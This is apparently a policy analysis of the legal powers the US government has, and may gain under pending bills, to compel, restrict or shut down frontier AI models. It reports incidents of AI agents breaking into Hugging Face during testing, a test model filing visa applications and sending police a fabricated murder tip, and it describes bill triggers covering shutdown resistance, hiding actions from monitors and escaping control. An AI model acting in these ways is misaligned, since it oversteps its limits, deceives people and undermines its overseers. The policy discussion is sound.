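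Congress will probably extend the DPA again. It has renewed the law at least 53 times since 1950, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). But the extension has become tied up with disputes over the budget and the war with Iran. Lawmakers had not agreed on a plan when they returned on 30 November, according to CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown*. Most of the DPA had already lapsed in October and November 2025. Because it can lapse when budget talks fail, the DPA is a poor basis for an emergency plan.

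A House bill, the DPA Modernization Act, would renew the DPA until 2031 but narrow Title I. The president could use Title I only in a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41–0 in April, but the bill had no Senate counterpart as of August. The change would make it slightly harder to threaten a company with the DPA in an ordinary contract dispute, but it would do little to stop a determined president, because presidents can easily declare emergencies.

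### Agreements between competitors

In a crisis, developers might need to do things that antitrust law discourages, such as agreeing to pause training or lending each other computing capacity. The DPA allows this through voluntary agreements, which the government used for oil during the Suez crisis. The provision for these agreements does not expire.

First, the president or an official acting for him finds that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence or preparedness. The government then invites companies to draft an agreement at meetings that officials attend and record. The attorney general, after consulting the Federal Trade Commission, must find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. Once the government publishes the agreement, it can last up to five years. The companies can then adopt plans of action, which detail how they will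 carry out the agreement in a particular situation. For AI, the agreement might cover emergency pauses in general, and a plan of action might list who calls whom and which training runs stop first.

Companies that follow a voluntary agreement have a defence if someone sues them under antitrust law, unless they acted in order to break that law. The agreement gives the government no power over a company that refuses to join.

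In June 2026 Trump authorised the Pentagon to make voluntary agreements with munitions companies. The effort had taken nine months by then, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Leverages Defense Production Act To Boost Munitions Collaboration Within Industry*, and CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* reports that Michael Cadenazzi, the official in charge, had been working on it since about September 2025. An AI agreement might go faster because only a few companies would need to sign it, but the government would have to negotiate it well before any emergency.

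### The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic

The government came close to testing the DPA on an AI company in February 2026. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon and was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified government networks, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). Anthropic's terms ruled out using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.

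The Pentagon had accepted these limits, but in January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave it 180 days to make all its AI contracts allow "any lawful use". The department argued that the law and the chain of command should decide how the military uses a product, and that a supplier should not have a veto. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that current models were not reliable enough to control weapons without human involvement and that mass surveillance was incompatible with democracy.

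Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and threatened to use the DPA unless Anthropic gave way by that Friday. The next day the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, explained that the answer depended on what exactly the Pentagon wanted:

- **Priority access to the existing service.** The government clearly has this power, but it was not what the two sides were arguing about.
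- **The same model without the contractual limits.** The government could say that it wanted the same product on different terms, and the allocation power lets the president set conditions. Anthropic could reply that the limits are part of the service, so the government was demanding something it does not sell. Rozenshtein thinks that the breadth of the law slightly favours the government.
- **A retrained model without built-in restrictions.** This looks much more like a new product, and the DPA does not clearly let the government order one. It would also raise an unsettled question about whether forcing a company to change a model's values violates its freedom of speech.

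Rozenshtein compares forced retraining to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. The DPA is a stronger basis than the law the FBI used, because Congress wrote it to compel companies, but a judge might still hesitate to make engineers build a capability that their employer had deliberately kept out of its product.

The three demands could easily come up together in an emergency. Officials fighting a cyberattack might want priority access to a model, then ask the developer to waive its usage policy, and then find that the model refuses the work. On his analysis, they would have good legal authority to demand priority access but very little to overcome the model's refusal.

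The government never issued the DPA order. On 27 February Trump and Hegseth announced that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. On 3 March Hegseth formally found that the company's Claude models posed a "significant supply chain risk". The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and barred contractors from using them in defence work. Rozenshtein had already pointed out that a product can hardly be both so essential that the government must compel its supply and too risky to use.

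Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. It won one case and lost the other. On 27 August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, set aside the designation made under a procurement law that covers sabotage or subversion by an "adversary". She held that openly enforcing contract terms was not sabotage, and that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

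On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation 2–1. The second law, from 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulation, whatever Anthropic's motives. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a defence system supported by Claude might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. He also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant to stop foreign saboteurs, not to threaten American companies that openly build safety restrictions into their products.

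Anthropic had challenged the ruling by mid-November. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) explains that, for now, the California injunction stands but Anthropic remains excluded from defence work.

Henderson's reading seems closer to what Congress had in mind, although the word "manipulate" is broad enough to make the majority's reading defensible. If the ruling survives, the government will be able to put strong pressure on any developer that wants defence business by threatening to exclude it. But exclusion is poorly suited to an emergency, because it stops the military from using a model without making the model any less dangerous elsewhere. It could also drive away the engineers whose help the government would need.

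### Eighteen days without Fable 5

The June action against Anthropic was much faster. On 2 June Trump had signed an executive order that set up a voluntary process for developers and the government to work together on new models. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted organisations for cyber defence.

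At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, after the government had learned of Amazon's findings about a way around the safeguards, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required a licence before any foreign national could access either model, and Fortune (2026) reported that this included Anthropic's own non-citizen staff. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality on short notice, so all of them lost access.

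Lutnick's letter gave two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a rule about items that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

Both were a stretch. The government had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology, or treated using a model over the internet as an export. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce had advised companies that remote access to software was generally not an export, and those opinions were still on its website. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers think it lacks that power now.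 The military intelligence rule names particular countries, but the letter applied to foreigners everywhere.

Mayer Brown does accept that the worry about foreign intelligence services had a factual basis, given what the models could reportedly do. But in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic described the technique as narrow and argued that the same standard would stop nearly every new model in the industry. It later tested several other models, including much weaker ones, and reported that they could find the same software vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but government testers could check such a claim in a few days, and it would have been better to do so before taking a model away from hundreds of millions of people.

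On 26 June Lutnick let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again. He also exempted Anthropic's foreign employees. For two weeks, the order had barred them from using the models whose security flaw it was meant to address. Also on 26 June, another developer said it was releasing its new models to a small group of partners first, at the government's request.

Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after 18 days, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It had also agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists commitments to give the government earlier access to important new models,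 report serious flaws quickly, set aside computing power for government research and assign technical staff to work alongside government testers.

So a power to license exports ended up shutting down a model, changing its safeguards and giving officials a bigger role in testing the next one. No law directly authorised Commerce to order any of these things. Anthropic accepted them while its most important product was offline.

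The courts may never rule on whether the letter was lawful. A customer with staff in Canada sued, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority, but the case may have become moot when the controls ended. The public also had little chance to judge the order while it was in force, because the government had not published the letter. Just Security had to infer the likely legal basis from press reports.

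In October Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official on Trump's "super intelligence" task force, extended the threat to all AI companies that do not cooperate with the government. He vowed in an interview to use export controls and other executive tools against them, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. His warning may make companies more helpful in an emergency. But it also gives them reason to wonder whether officials sent the next letter because they found a real danger or because they want to win an argument. A judge might wonder the same thing, since Lin had already found that the Pentagon used a security law to punish a company for its views.

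### Which orders would hold up in court?

| Power | Needs a declaration? | Supply a model | Change it | Halt training | Shut it down | Accept a supervisor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| National Emergencies Act | It is the declaration | No | No | No | No | No |
| IEEPA | Yes, about a foreign threat | No | No | Doubtful | For foreign adversaries only | No |
| Export controls | No | No | Only as a condition of relief | Untested; could bar foreign staff | Worked in June, on disputed grounds | Only as a condition of relief |
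| Section 706 | Yes; for wire facilities, war or a threat of war | Doubtful | No | Untested; could cut off a data centre | Untested | Untested; government control of a facility |
| DPA, Title I | No | Yes, if the company already sells it; disputed on new terms | Doubtful | Untested; could reassign chips | Doubtful | No |
| DPA voluntary agreements | No | By consent | By consent | By consent | By consent | By consent |
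| Supply-chain exclusion | No | No | Only through pressure | No | For federal work only | No |

The president has clear authority to give the government priority access to an existing model, to demand a developer's records under the Defense Production Act, to keep technology from foreign adversaries and to approve cooperation between competitors. These powers would help most if the government wanted AI to respond to some other crisis, or if a foreign government had stolen a model. They are much less useful when the danger comes from the company's own model.

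The biggest gap in the president's powers is that there is no clear way to halt a training run. A company that trains a model with American staff, on its own chips, for its own use, is not exporting anything or refusing a government contract. The president could try to use section 706, the allocation power or his constitutional authority. As long as Congress has said nothing, that constitutional authority would probably fall in what Justice Jackson called the "zone of twilight". Bills now before Congress would create shutdown powers. If Congress voted them down, the president's legal position could get worse, because in the steel case the Court counted a similar rejection against Truman.

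The law gives even less support for putting a government supervisor inside a laboratory. Officials can inspect records and premises, but the DPA doesn't authorize them to run a company or approve each of its decisions. Chu's team could do that at BP partly because federal law already put the government in charge of responding to oil spills.

Like seizure, these powers would do little about copies of a model already running on other people's servers. Prosecutors might be able to get a warrant to delete these copies. In 2021, the FBI used a warrant to delete malicious code from hundreds of hacked servers in the United States. But prosecutors would have to show a judge evidence of a crime, and the warrant would not cover servers abroad.

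In a real catastrophe, a president would probably give the order first and defend it later, and most companies would probably obey. Anthropic complied with the June letter the same evening, despite disagreeing with it. But it had refused Hegseth's request in February, when it had three days to think and believed the request was wrong. A developer told to halt a valuable training run might also want to see the legal basis, and its lawyers would have good reason to contest the order.

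## Who oversees frontier AI in the United States now?

No federal agency supervises frontier developers the way the Nuclear Regulatory Commission supervises reactors. Several bodies share oversight and depend mostly on what the companies agree to give them. Officials test some models before release, the White House has a signed promise from six companies, and a temporary task force is working out what else the government should do.

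### Reviews before release

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), Trump's executive order of 2 June, lets officials get early access to models that are good at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks, uses classified tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

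All of this is optional. The order does not authorise any mandatory licence or approval for new models, so a developer can skip the review or release a model despite a bad result. An earlier draft proposed 90 days of access. Trump was about to sign that draft in late May but held off after objections from industry, including from his former AI adviser David Sacks, according to a consultant quoted by PPC Land. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google called the signed version an important step.

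The order gave the Commerce Department only a consulting role, but in practice Commerce manages the reviews. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that the department has already reviewed top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Its specialists work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which the Biden administration founded as the AI Safety Institute and the Trump administration renamed in 2025. The center tests models for dangerous abilities and writes voluntary standards. It probably has more relevant expertise than any other civilian federal office, but it cannot demand access to a model, fine a company or block a release.

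Thirty days may well be enough to find out whether a model can hack, but a review before release doesn't address accidents during a company's own testing, which is when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

### Military systems

In early June Trump also signed a memorandum on AI in the military and intelligence agencies. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet*, it directs them to buy models from several companies and to make sure that nobody outside can, without prior approval, disable, degrade or modify a system that American forces depend on. The government can also end contracts with suppliers that repeatedly act against its policy. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) connects these rules to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

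The approval rule makes sense in a war, when no commander wants a model to stop working because its developer dislikes the operation. But it could cause problems in an AI emergency. If a developer discovered that one of its models was sabotaging users' systems, it would want to shut down or patch every copy at once. Some of those copies might be on the Pentagon's classified networks, where eight AI companies now have agreements to supply their systems. The developer would need permission for those copies, and the fact sheet does not identify who could give it outside working hours.

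The Pentagon also has an AI Futures Steering Committee, which Congress required in a defence act (AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")*). Its members include the deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee plans for the department and does not supervise AI companies.

### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and six technology executives signed a one-page agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, Elon Musk of xAI (now part of SpaceX), Sundar Pichai of Google and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, came to the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump.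 Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

Each company promised four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how they behave, during training and after release, and that stop them from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and makes sure that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls.
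4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people and oversees the repairs.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. The signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, according to Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*.

The outside auditor is the most useful of the four layers, but the accord leaves its design almost entirely to the companies. Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that the agreement creates no government-appointed auditor or common testing method. Each company can choose its own auditor, and the auditor reports to that company's board. None of the four layers requires anyone to send the findings to the government or the public. Companies choose their financial auditors too, but those auditors apply shared accounting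 standards and, for listed companies, answer to a regulator.

Administration officials met all six companies on 3 December and set dates for them, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December 2026 each company should have formed its internal team, hired an outside auditor and announced how it will put its controls in place. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance. Companies could therefore hire auditors a month before they finish the standards the auditors are supposed to check. That may not matter much, because a good auditor could help improve a draft. For now, though, nobody outside the companies can tell whether any of them is keeping its promise.

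### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. "Super Intelligence" is the name he wants federal agencies to use for AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the Force. Its other three leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, who runs the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources department. The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026).

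The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October, which began a 120-day period (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). That period ends around 12 February 2027, though the White House could extend it or transfer the work to an agency. The charter treats industry as the main manager of AI risk, according to officials cited in Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. Under the charter, the Force is to review how companies report hacks and other incidents, and recommend how the government could respond better under its existing powers. It will also consider whether the law should require such reports, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

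Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, lead a working group on implementing the accord. Michael leads a committee on reporting and response, Kupor leads one on critical infrastructure, and Ferguson leads one on law enforcement (CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*).

The Force faced its first incident before it had a charter. On 8 October Anthropic told officials that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's real website. The department did not process any of them. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) dates 19 of the forms to August 2025 and one to May 2026. In another test, on 18 July, a Claude model sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder, but a spam filter caught it. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September and told the police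 on 7 October.

On 9 October the Force's leaders told all AI companies to disclose incidents involving their models immediately, work with the authorities and repair any harm. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," they wrote. TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa*, citing Axios, noted that they did not specify a penalty or a way to enforce this. "Immediately" is also vague. Anthropic took nine days to tell the police after finding the tip, and a company could argue that it needed most of that time to work out what had happened.

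It is still unclear what the Force can make anyone do. Trump's announcement did not describe its authority, and El Cronista found nothing in the material released by then that gave the Force a role in enforcing the accord. Clayton has since said that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing. The Force's leaders have power through their other jobs. Ferguson's commission can investigate a company and sue it for deceiving consumers, which might include breaking a public promise about safety. Michael has influence over contracts that the companies want.

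The Justice Department announced its own AI task force on 5 November. It coordinates investigations and is the department's main contact with the Force. Prosecutors may have to notify the task force when they want to open an AI case and again before they bring charges, which could slow them down, according to The National Law Review.

Michael is an awkward choice to run the reporting system. He is supposed to develop a way for companies to give early warning of breaches and other problems, but he has also threatened uncooperative companies with export controls. A company with an ambiguous problem might reasonably wait until it knew more before telling him. Aviation regulators have long tried to prevent such delays by protecting pilots who promptly report their own mistakes, and the Force could offer developers similar protection.

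### The argument over self-policing

The administration's case for letting companies police themselves is mostly about speed and knowledge. Kupor told Curi that the worst approach would be to "assume a static set of knowledge" and build regulations on it. Sacks argued that the accord brings new transparency without a law or an international agreement that "could take years" (CBN's *Tech Leaders Agree to 'Self-Police' AI*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks the people at the laboratories have to accept responsibility (The Straits Times' *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton*).

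Kupor also believes that audits and direct reports to boards will have serious consequences under securities law. Directors who ignore a written warning are easier to sue than directors who never heard of the problem. He also said officials are "not just going to sit around and wait" for the companies' assurances, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. He has suggested that officials should be able to verify compliance themselves, but the accord does not give them a way to do so.

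Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, thinks this leaves the companies in charge of themselves. He said Trump's response to the industry's own warnings was to "rename it and tell the companies developing it to regulate themselves" (Gatz, *Warner Warns AI Risks ‘No Longer Theoretical’*, 2026). Warner told Reuters that talk of human extinction was "over the top", and that he worried more about swarms of AI agents taking over a bank, a water system or a hospital (The Straits Times' *'I'm not a doomer'*).

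Warner wants compulsory testing before release, overseen by a permanent safety board in the Commerce Department. On the day of the accord, he asked the Senate to pass his bill by unanimous consent, but Republican senator Ted Cruz blocked it by objecting (Belmore, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, 2026).

Kupor is probably right that a detailed technical rulebook would soon be out of date. But that is a much weaker argument against simple duties, such as reporting an escaped model within a day or keeping someone on call who can shut it down, because these would still make sense after several generations of models. The threat of lawsuits may make directors more careful, but it cannot help an official who needs a decision within the hour.

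The Philadelphia case supports both sides. Anthropic found the false tip by searching its own test records, and an outside inspector might never have found it. But Anthropic didn't find it until 72 days after the model sent it, and no federal rule required the company to look.

### Where people from industry sit

Trump's officials have brought people from the technology industry into all three of the roles that matter here.

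| People | Link to industry | Role in government |
| --- | --- | --- |
| President's science council | Mostly technology executives and investors | Advise |
| David Sacks | Venture capitalist | Helped decide policy as AI czar; now advises |
| Scott Kupor | Former managing partner of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz | Decides |
| Emil Michael | Former Uber executive | Decides |
| Executives in the Army Reserve | Meta, OpenAI and Palantir, among others | Advise |
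| US Tech Force | Recruits from the technology sector, with companies as partners | Operate government systems |

The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology has no power over companies. Its first 13 members, appointed in March, included Zuckerberg, Huang, Google co-founder Sergey Brin and investor Marc Andreessen, but only one academic researcher (Goldman, 2026, *Trump taps Zuckerberg, Huang, Ellison for tech advisory council*). None of the 13 came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Musk's companies.

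This council's advice could still matter a great deal, because the Force has asked it to write the government's report on AI risk. The report's subjects include cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability", according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. Zuckerberg and Huang could therefore help assess whether the promises they signed in September are enough. They know a lot about the subject, and the council may write a good report. But the Truman Committee's complaint about "subconscious gravitation" applies too, because a council mostly of executives and investors is unlikely to notice a bias that most of its members share.

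Sacks will lead that study. He was previously Trump's AI and crypto czar as a special government employee, a temporary official who can keep a private job and faces looser ethics rules than a permanent one. Particle News reported in March that he had finished his 130 days, the usual annual limit for such officials. The limit counts only days worked, which let him hold the post for more than a year. He now co-chairs the science council and takes part in the Force as an outsider. If PPC Land's source is right, he helped get the June order weakened after leaving the czar's job, so his change of title from policymaker to adviser may have made less difference than it seems.

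Kupor is more like McAdoo's railway managers, because he left his firm for a full-time public job. Andreessen, who co-founded that firm, sits on the science council. Kupor helps lead the Force and also decides whom much of the government can hire, so he has more say than any executive on the council.

In June 2025 the Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in its Reserve. They were Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI, Shyam Sankar of Palantir and Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI. They advise the Army part-time and could keep their company jobs, much like the dollar-a-year men, but unlike those men they do not supervise an industry. The June memorandum also creates a reserve of outside AI experts for national security work, but the fact sheet does not specify who can join or what they would do in a crisis.

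The US Tech Force does more practical work. Kupor's agency launched it in December 2025 to bring about 1,000 technologists into the government, typically for two years, and the June order directed him to expand its hiring of cybersecurity specialists. They could help defend a federal network against an AI attack, but nobody in the table has a government post that would let them log in to a developer's servers and stop the model.

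### The first day of an emergency

The published documents do not include a plan for the first day of an AI emergency. The company or a victim would probably detect the problem. The Force has told companies to report immediately, but according to the White House's account of the October meeting, Michael's committee still had to develop the reporting system. Until that system exists, a developer would probably call whichever officials it already knew at the FBI, the Commerce Department or the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian cyber defence agency.

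Older plans cover cyberattacks. A 2016 presidential directive gave the FBI the lead in investigating major incidents and the Department of Homeland Security the job of helping victims. It was written with human hackers in mind, but the same division of work would work tolerably well for a runaway AI agent that was breaking into other companies' computers. CISA could also order civilian federal agencies to disconnect an affected system, but it could not order a private hospital or the developer to do so.

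Somebody would then have to decide how serious the threat was. At the 3 December meeting, according to CNA, the companies and officials together repeated the government's view that recent discoveries by AI companies in cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The government may well be right, and it needed the companies' expertise to judge the threat. But some of those companies could have had a commercial interest in that conclusion, and the White House statement did not separate their view from the officials'.

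No one on the Force has clear legal authority to order a shutdown. The nearest precedent is the Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic. Winnerman's *They Banned the One AI Lab That Told the Truth*, an essay hostile to that order, concludes that the government has an off switch. The order worked because Anthropic chose to obey. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who signed the letter, is not one of the Force's four leaders, so even a repeat of the June order would depend on an official outside the group that is supposed to coordinate the response.

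## Who would hold emergency authority under new laws in the US, Britain and China?

Three bills in Congress would give US officials clear authority to stop a dangerous AI model, but each gives the job to a different department. Britain and China have general emergency laws that they could apply to AI.

### Homeland Security and the AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would give emergency authority to the secretary of Homeland Security. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The bill covers an AI system only if it took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, the company offers it to others, and the company earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

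The secretary could issue an order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred, which means one of four things:

- The model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something that its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown system.
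- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or getting unauthorised access to its own weights.

The secretary would act through the director of the cyber defence agency, CISA. He would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, but would not need their agreement. He could order the company to suspend particular accounts, cut off all users or shut the model down, but the order would have to be proportionate to the incident.

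Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company's engineers would carry out the order, because the bill gives Homeland Security no direct access to a developer's servers. The company would also have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, warn users where practicable and confirm that it had obeyed. CISA would then check the company's compliance, inspecting the premises if necessary. Company staff would have no formal say in the decision.

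A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force. He would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The bill sets no end date for an order, so a model could stay off until the secretary changed his mind or a court overruled him.

A company that defied an order could face a penalty of $20 million a day, but nobody would go to prison. For the smallest company covered, the penalty is about 15 times its average daily revenue from the model. A company earning $10 billion a year from a model takes in about $27 million a day, so it could afford to disobey for a while.

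The triggers are too narrow in one way and too broad in another. Hiding an action from a monitor counts as an incident even if nobody is hurt, so an AI customer service agent that deleted a log entry to hide a minor mistake could qualify. The proportionality rule should keep the response small, but the secretary would be the first to decide what is proportionate.

However, the bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The Hugging Face attack began in a test of a model that OpenAI had not released, so Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) raises the question of whether the bill would cover such an incident. The government could argue that the test was no longer structured once the agents got out. The requirement that the company already sells the system would be harder to get around. Congress could fix this fairly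 easily by covering models in internal use and any test that affects other people's computers.

The most useful part of the bill may be its requirement that covered companies maintain, before any emergency, the technical ability to stop a model and to suspend it for a particular account, user or pattern of use. Anthropic could not manage a partial shutdown when the June export controls arrived. A company that had practised partial shutdowns could give officials a better option than stopping a model entirely or leaving it running for everyone.

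### The Commerce Department and the FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a much longer bill on the same day. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) mostly concerns safety plans and outside audits, but section 8 would give the secretary of commerce an emergency power to suspend or restrict the development, sale or internal use of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The secretary could then halt a training run, which no current law clearly allows.

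The secretary would first have to find an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a present or impending risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model would have to do so by helping someone make or release a weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control. The definition excludes risks from lawful federal government activity, so the secretary could not use this power to stop the Pentagon from using a model dangerously but legally.

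The two bills would treat the same emergency differently. Suppose the hospital scheduling model copies itself onto outside servers. Under the Kill Switch Act, the model's unauthorised access to its own weights would probably be enough to justify an order. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary would also need grounds to think that the escape could lead to dozens of casualties or a billion dollars of damage. This requirement protects companies from overreaction, but in the first hours nobody may know enough to estimate the harm.

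The bill deals with this by allowing two kinds of order:

| | Provisional order | Final order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the secretary needs | A preliminary determination | A written finding with facts and reasons, after a provisional order |
| How long it lasts | Up to 45 days | 90 days, renewable with a new finding |
| Warning to the company | A chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent | The company can have a hearing first |
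| Review by a court | Only claims that the law itself is unconstitutional | Ordinary review, on an expedited schedule |
| Publication | Not required | Required, with redactions |

The secretary would have to consult a new under secretary for AI security, whom he would appoint and could overrule. A company would have 10 days to request a hearing on a provisional order, and the secretary would have 30 days to hold it and decide. He would have to show the company his evidence and prove his case, but he could choose the hearing officer. Congress would get a copy of every order within three days.

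Courts could review a provisional order only after a final one had followed, so an order as short as the one against Fable 5, which lasted 18 days, could begin and end without a judge considering whether the facts supported it. Keeping judges out for the first few days is defensible, because a court that suspended an order by mistake might let a model escape, but it is hard to justify keeping them out for 45 days on that ground.

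Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could face 10 years in prison. The order would also cover modified versions of the model, so a developer could not avoid it by retraining the model slightly and renaming it. In most cases, it would also cover later models trained largely on the model's outputs.

Company engineers would carry out these orders too, while much of the advice would come from outside auditors. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organisation", which would need to prove its independence from the AI industry. If the auditor found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the secretary as soon as practicable and within 72 hours, about as long as the whole Hugging Face attack lasted. Large developers would also have to give the Commerce Department three named contacts, a modest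 requirement that could prevent a lot of confusion on the first night of an emergency.

Section 8 would also bind the president. It would be the only lawful way for the federal government to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, and a company could sue over any other attempt. Howard Lutnick could no longer use an export control letter for that purpose. He could still cite another reason, such as foreign spying, and a court would have to determine his real reason.

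This clause also creates a conflict with the Kill Switch Act. No other law could authorise such a restriction unless it expressly referred to section 8, and the Kill Switch Act does not. If Congress passed both bills as they stand, a developer could challenge a Homeland Security order in the kind of catastrophe both are meant to address. The sponsors would need to choose one department, or at least state which takes priority.

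Even supporters of the FRONTIER Act want it to do more before a danger becomes an emergency. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent auditing of AI, wants the government to be able to make companies fix known weaknesses early. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. Both criticisms seem right. A secretary whose main tool is a shutdown will probably hesitate to use it, and a company engineer may know about the danger weeks before the auditor does.

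### A new department and a permanent ban

Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, want to restrict AI without waiting for an emergency. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposes to prohibit superintelligence permanently and to pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency has rules and a process for reviewing models. Advanced systems would then need federal approval before release, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

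The new Department of Artificial Intelligence would monitor frontier models at every stage. It would supervise companies as they removed dangerous abilities, such as resisting shutdown, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. A board of AI experts would advise it. Neither of the House bills provides for such continuous supervision inside a laboratory. Company staff would presumably still do most of the technical work, since a new department would take years to hire people who could do it.

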